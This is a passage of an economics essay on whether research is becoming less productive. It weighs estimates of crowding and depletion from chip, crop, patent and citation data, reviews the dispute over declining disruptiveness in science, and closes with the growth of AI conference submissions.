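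Guzey and colleagues also object that Bloom and colleagues switch units. Bloom and colleagues measure life expectancy in years because it rises in roughly a straight line. But they use percentages for crop yields and US TFP, even though crop yields have also risen in roughly straight lines, as has US TFP since 1950. Guzey and colleagues add that if an economist always picks the unit in which past progress looks steady, measured research productivity will depend only on the number of researchers.

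The inconsistency is real, but it matters less for corn and the whole economy than for chips. Switching from percentages to absolute steps divides the measured decline by the factor by which the technology improved. For chips that factor is over a million, which turns the decline into a rise. It is only about 1.7 for corn between 1969 and 2009, and about 3 for US TFP since the 1930s, so the 52-fold fall for corn becomes roughly 30-fold and the 41-fold fall for the economy becomes roughly 14-fold.

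For corn yields, it is harder to decide whose research to count. Clancy's corn example used research effort across all US agriculture, which stayed roughly constant. Bloom and colleagues count only research on corn, which grew several times over, so on their count each researcher adds far fewer bushels than before. Their count fits the technology more closely, but it also rises whenever companies move money from other farm research into corn, and it leaves out general plant science that helps every crop.

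The online appendix has figures for agriculture as a whole, which avoid some of this. In its robustness checks, which replace the graduate wage with two alternatives, research productivity in US agriculture fell by 2.4% to 2.7% a year between 1970 and 2007. Agricultural TFP grew by about 1.7% a year over that period. If research output is measured in absolute steps rather than percentage growth, research productivity therefore fell by only about 1% a year, so the choice of unit accounts for most of the decline in this sector.

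Alston and Pardey (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, dispute the farm results on further grounds. Bloom and colleagues mostly divide growth by the number of researchers working at about the same time. Alston and Pardey argue that this ignores how research adds to a stock of knowledge, which affects yields over many later years and gradually loses its value. Allowing for a fixed delay would change little if research effort grew at a steady pace, because every year's researcher count would be lower by the same proportion. The loss of value is harder to dismiss. If pests adapt to old varieties, for example, some of each year's research goes into replacing lost yield, so plant breeders could find as many improvements as ever while farmers saw smaller gains.

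Something similar may happen in manufacturing. Marginal Revolution's *The Rising Returns to R&D* (2025) reproduces the abstract of a study that used US Census data on manufacturers from 1976 to 2018. The study found that the productivity gain from an extra dollar of research had risen sharply, and concluded that research must also be becoming obsolete faster, with growing technological rivalry between firms. Each firm would then have to do more research to stay ahead of the others. Bloom and colleagues also allow that established firms may have shifted towards "defensive" research to protect their market position. To the extent that rivals cancel out one another's gains, the effect is closer to crowding than to depletion, because it depends on how many firms are competing now.

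### Are the input and output series right?

Guzey and colleagues also try to whittle away the 18-fold rise in chip researchers:

- Counting only semiconductor research cuts the rise to 8-fold.
- Assuming that half of this research now serves other products, such as solar cells and sensors, cuts it to 4-fold.
- Assuming that the typical researcher has slipped from the 99.75th to the 99.25th percentile of ability, and has a quarter as many ideas as a result, removes the rest.
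- Assuming that ageing, bureaucratic firms make it twice as hard to get an idea into production leaves chip ideas twice as *easy* to find as in 1971.

They call this a hypothetical exercise, and think it very unlikely that the number of researchers per doubling stayed constant. Only the 8-fold figure comes from measurement, and it is the most conservative estimate in Bloom and colleagues' table. The assumption about ability partly double-counts, because dividing spending by a wage already gives less weight to people who earn less. If ageing firms have made researchers less effective, that would also help explain falling output per researcher, so depletion may not have caused all of it.

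Estimates of output per researcher in the chip industry all show a large decline, ranging from 8-fold to 26-fold when those based on Intel alone are excluded. The Intel-only estimates show a decline of about 350-fold, which is why the blog Nintil asks whether Intel in particular has become worse at research. But Intel accounted for only 0.4% of the industry's research spending in 1971, so an Intel-only series mostly reflects the company's growth from a start-up into a giant and is a poor guide to how hard chips are to improve.

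Guzey and colleagues make a stronger case against using total factor productivity (TFP) to measure technological progress. US TFP fell by about 2% between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on a chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000 and crop yields rose by 16%. Italy's TFP was lower in 2019 than in 1970. Recessions and bad management affect TFP, as inventions do, and TFP largely misses free products such as Wikipedia.

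So TFP is a poor measure of how much people invented in a given decade. But its errors would have to be enormous for research productivity to have stayed constant over seventy years. Research effort rose 23-fold, so if true technological growth started near 1.5% a year, it would have had to reach about 35% a year to keep pace.

Research effort rose 23-fold, so if true technological growth started near 1.5% a year, it would have had to reach about 35% a year for output per researcher to stay constant.

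### Weaker recruits

Guzey and colleagues were guessing when they assumed a drop in researchers' ability. In *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, Ekerdt and Wu (2024) try to measure such a drop for the whole economy. In their model, workers choose between research and other jobs according to where they would do best, so as research expands, it draws in people with less talent for research. They combine the model with data on earnings in research and in other work, and conclude that the average ability of researchers has fallen substantially.

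In slides from January 2025, Ekerdt and Wu call this part of the decline transitory. Research can't take up a growing share of the workforce forever, and once the share levels off, researchers' average ability should stop falling, whereas depletion has no such end point.

The distinction affects forecasts. Suppose technology has grown by 1% a year while the number of researchers grew by 4%, so that r, the long-run return to research, appears to be 0.25. If falling ability meant that effective research grew by only 2% a year, r is really 0.5, and future growth in research will produce twice as much progress as we would expect from the headcount. Ekerdt and Wu's correction is about this large, and nearly doubles the long-run growth in income per person that Jones-type models predict.

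Bloom and colleagues' wage adjustment should already capture some of any fall in researchers' ability. But their online appendix shows that US research effort rises at about the same pace whether it is measured by spending or by the number of researchers. Ability may not have fallen much, or spending on equipment and software may have risen enough to hide the fall. Or the average graduate may also have become less able as more people went to college, which would make the graduate wage a poor yardstick. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge this last problem, and when they assume that the wage of a graduate of constant quality grew one percentage point a year faster than the recorded wage, research productivity for the whole economy falls by 4.1% a year.

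Weaker recruits therefore probably explain part of the decline, separately from crowding and depletion. So, probably, does the burden of knowledge, the idea that researchers need ever more training to reach the frontier.

### More patents, less growth

Growth could also slow because firms make less use of new ideas, even if researchers find as many as before. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) test this in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* by following the patents of all US firms over 45 years and looking separately at how research leads to patents and how patents lead to growth.

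They find that the average number of patents per unit of research has increased, and that patents respond to extra research at least as strongly as they used to. The relationship between a firm's patent growth and its labour productivity growth has stayed fairly steady. But at any given rate of patent growth, firms now grow more slowly than they once did.

According to an essay in the magazine Asterisk, the 2025 version of *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* found that the average firm's ratio of patents to research spending rose by 50% after 1977, though the ratio varies too much to be confident that it rose at all. Because firms may now patent more trivial things, Fort and colleagues also counted "breakthrough" patents, whose text differs from earlier patents and resembles later ones. Firms now produce three times as many of these per research dollar as in 1977. The paper's abstract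 is more cautious, and reports little evidence that firms share a common decline in high-quality patenting.

An essay in Asterisk argues that the slowdown comes from markets, because the most productive firms no longer take as much business from less productive ones and good ideas therefore spread less widely. Its evidence includes a fall in the stock-market value of the average patent. That evidence is ambiguous, because investors would also pay less for a patent if it were a smaller improvement or if more rivals had patented something similar. Patent counts have the further weakness that they depend on how eager firms are to file.

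Even if the patent data are sound, the two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Fort and colleagues link the *growth* of patents to the growth of productivity. If that link is stable, steady percentage growth in productivity requires a growing number of patents, and if patents per unit of research stay constant, research must grow too. Like Clancy's cooks, each researcher would then have as many ideas as before, but each idea would produce less percentage growth.

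The papers do conflict over the growth that patents can't explain. Bloom and colleagues' method counts any slowdown in growth as a fall in research productivity, whatever its cause. If part of the slowdown arose after the research stage, their β for the whole economy is too high, even before any allowance for crowding. The correction is limited, though, because slower TFP growth accounts for less than a factor of two of the 41-fold fall in research productivity. The 23-fold rise in research effort accounts for the rest.

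## Estimates of crowding from patents and research spending

Falling output per researcher is compatible with almost any value of λ, so economists have tried to estimate λ directly, mostly from patents. Their estimates average about 0.2. Taken at face value, this means severe crowding, but unreliable data and missing inputs can also produce a figure that low.

### Fitting the equation to patent counts

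Let new patents stand for new ideas, and let the accumulated stock of past patents stand for the technology level A. Taking logarithms of the Jones equation then gives

log(new patents) = constant + λ × log(research effort) + φ × log(stock of past patents)

A regression finds the values of λ and φ that best fit the data. If two countries start with the same number of researchers and the same stock of patents, and one then hires 10% more researchers and gets 2% more patents than the other, λ is about 0.2.

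Economists usually pool data from many countries and years. They often include a constant for each country, because some patent more readily than others, and one for each year, because patenting everywhere rises and falls with the world economy. The estimate of λ then depends on whether patents rise fastest in the countries where research effort rises fastest.

TFP growth can replace patents as the measure of output, but its logarithm is undefined in years when TFP falls. TFP estimates also depend heavily on how statisticians construct them. Erdil and colleagues compare two sources on China after 1978. One puts TFP growth at 3.6% a year and the other puts it near zero, partly because the two sources start from different GDP figures.

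Comparing countries also misses duplication across borders. Suppose the world's discoveries are proportional to the square root of the number of researchers (λ = 0.5), and each country's share of discoveries matches its share of researchers. A country with 1% of the world's researchers that doubles their number will almost double its own discoveries, but about half of the gain comes from discoveries that other countries would have made. A regression on such small countries would put λ close to 1. Crowding across borders pushes the published estimates up, so it can't explain why they are so low.

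### What individual studies found

One early study, Michael Porter and Scott Stern's *Measuring the "Ideas" Production Function* (2000), measured output by patents and effort by the number of full-time-equivalent researchers. Pessoa's *“Ideas” driven growth* (2005) counted US patents granted to residents of OECD countries, which are mostly rich. Because the patents all came from one office, inventors from every country faced the same rules.

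Pessoa found diminishing returns to researchers and to the stock of ideas when either rose alone, but increasing returns when both rose together. In the Jones equation, λ and φ are each below 1 but add up to more than 1. That makes r larger than 1, so the stock of patents would eventually grow faster than research effort. US TFP has grown much more slowly than research effort, so a 1% larger stock of patents evidently doesn't mean that technology is 1% better.

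*R&D, Innovation and Output* (Ulku, 2007) used data from 41 countries inside and outside the OECD and found that a rise in the share of researchers in the workforce increased innovation only in OECD countries with large markets. Crowding probably doesn't explain the lack of an effect elsewhere, because a country with few researchers should have less of it. Researchers in smaller or poorer economies may spend more time adapting foreign technology, which rarely earns a patent. A regression would still give these countries a λ near zero.

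Some economists estimate the same equation to choose between two families of growth model. Jones's semi-endogenous model has φ below 1. In the rival Schumpeterian models, φ is 1 and a growing economy spreads its researchers over a growing number of products. Madsen (2007), in *Semi-Endogenous Versus Schumpeterian Growth Models*, tested both on measures of innovation and product variety in OECD countries over the past century. His results favoured the Schumpeterian models, and he concluded that the data were inconsistent with semi-endogenous theory.

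Estimates of crowding depend on the choice of model. If research effort and the number of products both double, growth in a Schumpeterian model stays the same. An economist who assumes that φ is 1 but ignores the number of products will see twice the effort and no extra growth, and will conclude that λ is zero. One who divides effort by the number of products could find a λ of 1 in the same data. In this example, the researchers are spread across more products and don't get in each other's way. So if Madsen is right, some of the apparent crowding in simpler regressions is only this dilution of effort. Dilution can't be the full explanation, though, because Bloom and colleagues also found falling research productivity within single products such as computer chips.

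### The two averages

*Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* (Sequeira and Neves, 2020) combined the published estimates of λ in a meta-regression, which uses each estimate as a data point to test which features of the studies go with higher or lower values. The average estimate was around 0.2.

They also found some evidence of publication bias. This normally happens when studies that find no effect are harder to publish, or when researchers try other specifications until an effect appears. This bias would make the published estimates of λ too high on average, and so understate crowding.

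The estimates varied with the design of the study:

| Feature of the study | Estimates of λ tend to be |
|---|---|
| Measures research effort by labour | higher |
| Uses instrumental variables | higher |
| Includes variables for international linkages | higher |
| Uses population to represent the stock of knowledge | higher |
| Uses population to represent research effort | lower |
| Samples only rich countries | lower |

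The most important result is that using instrumental variables raises the estimates of λ on balance. An instrument is something that changes research effort but has no other connection with patents, such as a tax credit introduced for unrelated reasons. If random error accounts for 60% of the variation in measured research effort, a simple regression will estimate a true λ of 0.5 as 0.2, because most of the apparent changes in effort never happened and so had no effect on patents. A good instrument removes this bias, along with the upward bias that arises when promising discoveries attract more researchers. Since instruments raise the estimates on balance, measurement error is probably the larger problem, and the true λ is probably above the average estimate.

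Population is a very rough measure of research effort, so measurement error could also explain the low estimates from studies that use it. The lower estimates for rich countries could reflect real crowding, because rich countries do most of the world's research. They could also reflect measurement error, because rich countries differ less from one another than countries in a mixed sample do, and errors affect a regression more when there is less real variation. Ulku's finding that extra researchers helped only in some of the richer countries doesn't fit easily with either explanation.

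The same two economists, Neves and Sequeira, had earlier done a similar exercise for the effect of past knowledge. *Spillovers in the production of knowledge* (2018) found that the average φ was highly significant and around 0.8, below one but close to it. Estimates were higher in studies that allowed for foreign inputs, and lower in those that used regional data, sampled only rich economies or measured past knowledge by something other than the stock of patents.

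Taken literally, a φ of 0.8 means that researchers benefit greatly from their predecessors' work, with no fishing out. It also makes β 0.2, so with a λ of 0.2, r is 1. This value is very sensitive to errors because calculating it involves dividing by a small β. With the same λ, r would be 0.67 if φ were 0.7 and 2 if φ were 0.9.

### How a patent stock can hide the effect of researchers

The stock of patents is the sum of past flows, which can distort both averages. Suppose one country has 1,000 researchers and another has 2,000, and each researcher earns one patent every ten years regardless of earlier discoveries. The true λ is 1 and the true φ is 0. The first country gets 100 patents a year and the second gets 200. If a patent counts towards the stock for ten years, and both countries have kept up this pace for at least that long, their stocks are 1,000 and 2,000.

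The number of researchers and the stock of patents now predict new patents equally well, so a regression can't distinguish the true values (λ = 1, φ = 0) from λ = 0 and φ = 1, or from any mixture in which the two add up to 1. If the counts of researchers contain errors and the counts of patents don't, the regression will attribute too much to the stock of patents. It could easily estimate λ at 0.2 and φ at 0.8 for two countries with no crowding.

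These are almost exactly the two published averages. The averages could still be right, since a true λ of 0.2 and a true φ of 0.8 would give the same results. But Neves and Sequeira found that φ is lower when economists measure past knowledge by something other than the patent stock, as we would expect if the patent stock were inflating φ. Giving each country its own constant removes permanent differences between countries, but it doesn't solve the problem if researchers, patents and the patent stock all rise together within each country.

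### Patents as a measure of ideas

A change in intellectual property rules can also raise or lower the number of patent filings without any change in research, as Erdil and colleagues point out. This does little harm if it affects every country at once, because the constant for each year absorbs it. But if a government strengthens patent rights in the same year that it raises research spending, the regression will attribute the extra filings to the increased spending, and the estimate of λ will be too high.

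Strategic filing also tends to hide crowding. A firm may surround one invention with a dozen patents to keep rivals away, and it has more reason to do so when it has more rivals. If the number of firms in a field doubles, the number of patents could double too, while the number of useful ideas rises by only a quarter.

The effect of duplicate research on patent counts depends on whether an economist counts grants or applications. When two laboratories make the same invention, a patent office should grant only one patent, so a count of grants correctly leaves out the duplicate, while a count of applications may include both. If the slower laboratory learns of its rival's success and gives up before filing, its work adds to measured research effort but to neither count of patents. A regression treats this work as effort that produced nothing, and correctly gives a lower estimate of λ. The estimate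 also falls when a firm keeps a successful invention secret, but this is an error, because that research did produce something.

Most of these regressions also leave out equipment. In *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function*, Growiec, McAdam and Mućk (2023) built a measure of US research capital and related it, together with research labour, to patent applications from 1968 to 2019. They estimated that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, which measures how easily one can replace the other, is 0.7 to 0.8. A value below 1 means that both are essential.

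If the elasticity of substitution between researchers and equipment is 0.75, adding researchers while equipment stays fixed can raise output only up to a limit. When the two inputs start with equal weight, doubling the researchers raises output by 39%, a tenfold increase raises it by 155%, and output can never exceed eight times its original level. An economist who counted only researchers would wrongly attribute these diminishing returns to crowding.

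In most countries, though, equipment has grown along with the number of researchers. A regression that includes only labour then attributes the equipment's contribution to researchers, so its estimate of λ is too high. This may be why Sequeira and Neves found higher estimates in studies that measure effort by labour. Errors in the spending data would produce the same gap, because they would lower the estimates from studies that use spending. In his review of the literature on semi-endogenous and Schumpeterian models, Herzer says these studies may contain mistakes in interpolating missing years and adjusting spending for inflation.

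### When effort and technology rise together

Even perfect data couldn't reveal λ if research effort and technology had both grown at constant rates, because steady trends identify only r. The United States comes close to this case. Between 1948 and 2014, TFP grew by 1.41% a year on average and research effort by 5.15%, using Bloom and colleagues' data. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of about 0.27. All of the following combinations have that r:

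| λ | β | φ | TFP growth just after a sudden doubling of research effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.65 | −2.65 | 2.8% |
| 0.5 | 1.83 | −0.83 | 2.0% |
| 0.2 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 1.6% |

Each row fits the two average growth rates equally well, although φ is strongly negative in the first and slightly positive in the last. (Starting in the 1930s makes β about 1.1 when λ is 0.2, because TFP growth slowed over the longer period.)

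Fluctuations in actual growth rates could in principle separate the two exponents, but Erdil and colleagues found that research effort and TFP have a correlation of 0.974 in these data. As a rule of thumb, a correlation of ρ between the two series multiplies the useful number of observations by 1 − ρ². Here that factor is about 0.05, so 67 years of data provide about as much information as three independent observations. Matching the precision of 67 independent years would take about 1,300 years of data like these.

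They tried to estimate both exponents anyway. Since US TFP fell between 1976 and 1983, they couldn't use the simple regression in logarithms. Instead, they added random shocks to the Jones equation and looked for the parameters that made the observed path of TFP most likely. They then repeated the fit on 100 resampled versions of the data to see how much the estimates varied.

| | Best estimate | Standard error |
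|---|---|---|
| λ | 1.33 | 0.82 |
| β | 5.42 | 2.51 |
| r, if λ is positive | 0.25 | 0.06 |

The usual 95% range for λ runs from about −0.3 to 2.9, which is compatible with research having no effect, the patent average of 0.2, no crowding, and researchers strongly helping one another. λ was negative in 6 of the 100 repetitions, which would mean that research slows progress. Erdil and colleagues also tested whether λ could be zero and got a p-value of 0.13, too high to rule it out by the usual standard of 0.05.

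The estimates also depend on whether one assumes that researchers working in the same year each have their own luck or share it, as when a new instrument helps everybody at once. Erdil and colleagues report that the choice between these assumptions substantially changes the estimates of λ, β and r.

Erdil and colleagues conclude that the US data provide only weak evidence that measured research effort affects TFP at all, which they say strengthens Guzey and colleagues' criticism of how Bloom and colleagues measured effort. They are right that anyone who believes in the link needs other reasons to do so. But the failure to rule out a λ of zero is hardly evidence against the link. With a standard error of 0.82, the test would rule out zero less than a quarter of the time even if the true λ were 1, so it would probably have failed to do so even with a perfectly good measure of research effort.

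The estimate of r is much more precise if λ is positive. Dividing the growth rates gives nearly the same answer, though Erdil and colleagues warn that this shortcut can mislead when λ is small. A technology with a low λ may spend decades away from its long-run path.

Data from many countries can help, because research effort doesn't grow at the same rate everywhere. But most of the series still trend upwards, and two trending series can look closely related when neither affects the other. Economists call this a spurious regression. In *Semi-endogenous versus Schumpeterian growth models*, Herzer found much support for Schumpeterian theory in the studies he reviewed, but warned that spurious regressions may account for some of it. He also objected to using patents to measure knowledge.

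### Putting the average to use

The figure of 0.2 is most useful for rough predictions about patents. The published regressions suggest that if national research effort rises by 10%, a 2% increase in patents within a few years is a safer guess than a 10% increase. This prediction doesn't depend on why λ is low, as long as the cause persists. Errors in the data probably make 2% too low, but the studies give little support for anything close to 10%.

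The same figure is much weaker evidence of duplication. Erdil and colleagues write that the average can be interpreted as a stepping-on-toes effect, in which research is hard to carry out in parallel. But a low λ in a patent regression could equally come from poor counts of researchers, or from attributing the effect of their work to the patent stock. In either case, there may be little duplication for a government to remove by reorganising its laboratories.

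A national average also may not apply to a single field. When a country hires more researchers, they spread over hundreds of fields, and some of them open new ones. A field that doubles its staff in two years can't spread its new researchers this way, so it could be much more crowded than the average. But a small field with many untried approaches could be much less crowded. For machine learning, 0.2 is therefore at best a starting guess.

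A forecaster who uses the patent estimate of 0.2 for λ also needs a β that goes with it. The β of 3.65 from the US data assumes a λ of 1, so it should not be combined with a λ of 0.2. Together they make r about 0.05, so research effort growing at 5.15% a year would raise TFP by less than 0.3% a year in the long run, a fifth of the actual rate. The forecaster should keep r at 0.27, which means lowering β to 0.73 if λ is 0.2, or to 1.83 if λ is 0.5. The long-run forecast is the same in both cases.

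## What publication records show about large scientific fields

Patents cover only inventions that somebody wants to own. Published papers are the main record of the rest of science, and counts of papers show no slowdown. A chart in Dashun Wang and Albert-László Barabási's textbook *The Science of Science* shows the yearly numbers of papers and authors growing at almost the same rate through the twentieth century. But scientists need publications whether or not they have made a big discovery, so a steady number of papers per author is little evidence of progress. People who study science therefore look at which papers later researchers cite.

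### Fewer newcomers at the top

Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, come closest to the question of crowding because they compare fields by size as well as by date. They used 90 million papers from 1960 to 2014, with 1.8 billion citations between them, in 241 subjects, and measured a field's size by the number of papers published in it each year. They expected the most-cited papers in a large field, which they call its canon, to remain the most cited and few new papers to join them.

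In electrical and electronic engineering, citations became more concentrated as the field grew:

| Papers published per year | Citations going to the top 0.1% of papers | To the top 1% | To the bottom half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.5% | 8.6% | 43.7% |
| 50,000 | 3.5% | 11.9% | just over 20% |
| 100,000 | 5.7% | 16.7% | just over 20% |

To measure turnover, Chu and Evans ranked each field's 50 most-cited papers every year and correlated the ranking with the next year's. A correlation of 1 would mean the order never changed. The correlation was about 0.25 in fields with 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 in fields with 100,000. In the largest fields, papers in the top 1% had no drop in yearly citations from one year to the next, while papers just below them had a drop of about 17%.

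New papers in large fields were less likely to reach the top 0.1%, even for a single year, but those that did got there faster. The typical successful paper published in 1980 took nine years in a field with 1,000 papers a year and less than one year in a field with 100,000. Chu and Evans conclude that papers in large fields rarely gain readers gradually through other papers' reference lists.

Chance alone would produce some of this pattern. Luck will typically raise or lower a paper's yearly citation count by about 45% if it can expect 5 citations, and by less than 5% if it can expect 500. Rankings in a small field would therefore change more from year to year, and more of its papers would reach the top for a single year by luck. But luck makes citations look more unequal in small fields, so it can't explain why the top papers take a larger share in big ones.

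Large fields also tend to be older, and a field might grow because it has already settled on a good canon. In their *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, Chu and Evans compare each field with itself and control for the passage of time. A tenfold increase in papers then raises the correlation by 0.09, about as much as 15 years of ageing. That is a little over a third of the raw trend, which is about 0.25 for each tenfold increase. They concede that they can't rule out the possibility that settling on a good canon makes a field grow.

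### Less per paper, but more in total

Chu and Evans also used a measure of disruption, which is positive when later papers tend to cite a paper without citing the work it built on. The last column below shows their shares multiplied by the size of the field.

| Papers per year | Share with positive disruption | Share among the most disruptive 5% of all papers | Number among the most disruptive 5% |
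|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 49% | 8.8% | 88 |
| 10,000 | 27% | 3.6% | 360 |
| 100,000 | 13% | 0.6% | 600 |

A paper in the largest fields is about one-fifteenth as likely to be highly disruptive as one in the smallest, but the largest fields produce about seven times as many such papers. If we treat papers as effort and highly disruptive papers as output, the exponent is about 0.6 between the first two rows and 0.2 between the last two. The exponent falls as the field grows, as it did in the example with ten approaches.

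These exponents show that large fields can advance more slowly per paper without advancing more slowly overall. They aren't estimates of λ, because they compare different fields in different years, and a researcher who splits one result into two papers would lower them without hindering anyone else's research.

### Limited attention

Chu and Evans suggest two reasons why too many papers might slow a field's progress. First, readers who can't keep up judge new work by how it relates to papers they already know, so authors tie their work to those papers and avoid ideas that are hard to relate to them. Second, new ideas compete with one another, and if they arrive too quickly, newer ones displace each idea before it can spread through the field.

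Suppose each researcher writes two papers a year and reads 200 of the field's new ones. Each paper then gets 100 readers on average, whatever the size of the field. That is a fifth of a field with 500 researchers and 1,000 new papers, but only 0.2% of a field with 50,000 researchers and 100,000 new papers. If people choose what to read at random, two researchers in the small field will have read about 40 of the year's papers in common. Two in the large field will usually have read none in common, and the classics may be the only papers everyone there knows.

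Limited attention is a separate problem from duplicated effort. Even if all 50,000 researchers worked on different topics, the field would lose good ideas because too few people heard about them. Assigning people to different approaches would reduce duplication but wouldn't get overlooked papers read, whereas better journals or search tools might. Limited attention is still crowding in the strict sense, since each paper would reach more of the field if the same work came out over a longer period. But most of the damage comes later, when researchers fail to build on ideas they never saw, so it would mostly not show up in a regression of this year's discoveries on this year's number of researchers.

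The best evidence for this mechanism comes from following individual authors. In electrical and electronic engineering, the same author's citations were about two percentage points more likely to go to a paper in the top 0.1% when the field was ten times larger. The field's size when an author wrote a paper mattered far more than its size when the author started out, so the change doesn't come only from a new generation of authors with narrower reading habits.

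A paper may only need to reach its own specialty, not the whole field. If the 50,000 researchers form a hundred specialties of 500 people, each paper can still reach a fifth of the people who need it. Chu and Evans accept that progress may now happen within such specialties, which they can't separate in their data, but they point out that journals, departments and promotions follow the boundaries of the wider fields.

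Having the same most-cited papers for decades doesn't prove that a field is stagnant either. A 1976 paper on a method for measuring protein has been the most-cited article in molecular biology since 1982, yet Chu and Evans admit that hardly anyone would call the field stagnant. The situation in genetics is more worrying. *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored* describes promising human genes that nobody studies, although the technology to do so exists. Its possible explanations include grants, career prospects and a lack of reagents, so inattention may be only part of the problem.

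### The dispute over disruptiveness

In 2023, Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in *Nature* that papers and patents had become much less disruptive over several decades. They used the CD index (for "consolidating" and "disruptive"), which looks at what other researchers cite in the five years after a paper appears:

CD = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

The disruption index scores a paper as (F − B) / (F + B + R), where F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, B is the number that cite both, and R is the number that cite its references but not the paper. The index runs from −1 to 1. If six later papers cite only the new paper, four cite both and ten cite only its references, the score is (6 − 4) / 20 = 0.1. Watson and Crick's paper on the structure of DNA, which made earlier models obsolete, scores 0.62.

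Between 1945 and 2010, the average disruptiveness score of papers fell from 0.36 to 0 in the physical sciences and from 0.52 to 0.04 in the social sciences. For patents on drugs and medicine, it fell from 0.38 to 0.03 between 1980 and 2010. The number of highly disruptive papers stayed roughly constant while the total number of papers grew enormously, which, taken literally, means the extra papers added almost no breakthroughs.

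*Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (Holst, Algaba and colleagues, 2024) traces most of the fall to missing data. If a database lists no references for a paper, B and R are both zero, and a single citation gives the paper a perfect score of 1. The original data contained about 970,000 papers and 142,000 patents with that score, but a software bug had hidden them from the published charts. Holst and colleagues manually checked 100 such patents, and 100 such papers from a different database; 98 of the patents and 93 of the papers did have references. These errors were more common in older records. Without the perfect scores, the decline almost vanished for papers and shrank substantially for patents.

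Removing every perfect score is a crude correction because it also removes any truly pioneering papers. In *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) replied that a fifth of the records they could check in the critics' main database were not research. The sample included children's books and *For Dummies* guides, which cite nothing. Of the 100 papers that Holst and colleagues had checked, 48 were also in the database behind the original study, and 45 of those had their references properly recorded there.

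Park and colleagues also re-ran their analysis with the critics' adjustment for papers without references. The average score still fell by 0.082 for papers and 0.155 for patents, and both declines were statistically significant. They compared the decline for papers to the gap in score between an average paper and a Nobel winner's paper.

Both sides can be largely right. A fall of 0.082 is only about a fifth of the original fall in the physical and social sciences, while 0.155 is about half of the original fall for patents. These comparisons are rough because the regressions also adjust for other things. When *Nature* published the exchange in August 2026, the critique had a softer title, which said that data errors "can partially drive" the decline. Vincent Ginis, who led the critique, said in a statement from Vrije Universiteit Brussel that the findings don't show science becoming *more*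 groundbreaking.

The index has another weakness. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025) argue in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* that scores fall as more papers appear and reference lists get longer. In the example above, if two of the six papers that cited only the new work had also cited one of its sources, the score would have dropped from 0.1 to −0.1, even though the new work was just as original. The Economist's *Maybe scientific progress isn't slowing after all* (2026) reports that the re-analysis by Petersen and colleagues suggests disruptiveness may even have risen between 2005 and 2015. Macher and colleagues found in *The Illusive Slump of Disruptive Patents* (2023) that the number of highly disruptive patents has grown since 1980, especially in information technology. Citation inflation could also exaggerate the differences that Chu and Evans found between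 small and large fields.

Park and colleagues count nearly 100 other studies that find a decline, including some that don't use citations. Many of the citation-based ones use versions of the same index, so they may share its faults. A modest decline seems likely, at least for patents, but it is weak evidence about crowding. The regressions that produced the figures of 0.082 and 0.155 adjust for the number of new papers or patents in each field, so the growth of fields is unlikely to be the main cause of the remaining decline.

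Titles and keywords offer a check that doesn't depend on citations. Staša Milojević counted the different topics in a fixed-size sample of phrases from paper titles. The number rose for most of the twentieth century, then levelled off and recently began to fall slightly. Nicolas Carayol and two colleagues found that between 1999 and 2013 the number of distinct keywords grew more slowly than the number of papers. More papers per topic could mean more duplication, but it could also mean that problems now need more attempts, or that authors have settled on a common vocabulary.

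### The burden of knowledge

Output per researcher could also fall if newcomers have more to learn, which Benjamin Jones (not the economist behind the Jones equation) calls the burden of knowledge. Newcomers can respond by training longer, or by mastering a narrower area and working with specialists in others.

Both responses reduce how much each researcher produces. Someone who finishes training at 25 and retires at 65 has 40 years for research, and finishing at 30 cuts that by an eighth. If a problem that one generalist used to solve in a year now takes three specialists a year, output per researcher drops by two-thirds. Team size rose between 1945 and 2010, and this was the largest of several long-run changes in science that Park and colleagues compared.

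The burden of knowledge differs from both crowding and depletion. Halving the number of researchers would reduce crowding but wouldn't shorten anyone's training. And there may be as many good ideas as ever for a person who knows enough to find them. A better textbook, or software that lets people use a result without mastering it, could reduce the burden but couldn't add ideas to a field that had run out of them.

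The Jones equation has no separate term for the burden of knowledge. The burden grows as knowledge accumulates, so an economist who fits the equation will mostly attribute its effect to β, along with the effect of depletion. The result also depends on who counts as a researcher. If the count includes only people who have finished training, longer training reduces the number of researchers and leaves the output of each one unchanged.

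### Artificial intelligence

In 2024, Charlie Harrison looked for signs of this burden in 5,186 AI papers published between 1983 and 2023 in twelve long-established journals and conferences, and in 1,422 prominent preprints. The average numbers of authors and references both rose, and they rose faster among the preprints.

This is weak evidence, as Harrison later acknowledged. One reader objected that supervisors now expect students to write more papers, which gives students a reason to share authorship. Large experiments also need more engineers, regardless of how much each one has to know, and reference lists get longer when there is more to cite. Harrison didn't measure how long AI researchers train, how old they are when they first publish or how narrowly they specialise, which would have been better tests. His sample also averages only about 125 journal and conference papers a year and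 leaves out many newer venues.

The field's growth is much easier to document. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS received 21,575 submissions in 2025, up from 9,467 in 2020, or about 18% growth a year, according to *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, received 19,797 submissions in 2026, according to *ICLR 2026 Submission Storm*, a forum post by root. The Taiwanese news site 鉅亨網, in *AI研究格局巨變*, reports an analysis of the 5,356 papers ICLR accepted, about 27% of those submissions. *CVPR 2026 Fields 16,000+ Paper Submissions on Technical Advances in AI* (2026), from the Computer Vision Foundation, reports 16,092 submissions to the foundation's CVPR conference, 24% more than in 2025.

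These three figures add up to more than 57,000 submissions. There are fewer distinct papers, because authors often send a rejected paper to the next conference. Even so, AI research is now well within the size range where Chu and Evans found few disruptive papers and a stable canon. Artificial intelligence was among the ten largest subjects in their data, which end in 2014 and so miss most of the recent expansion.

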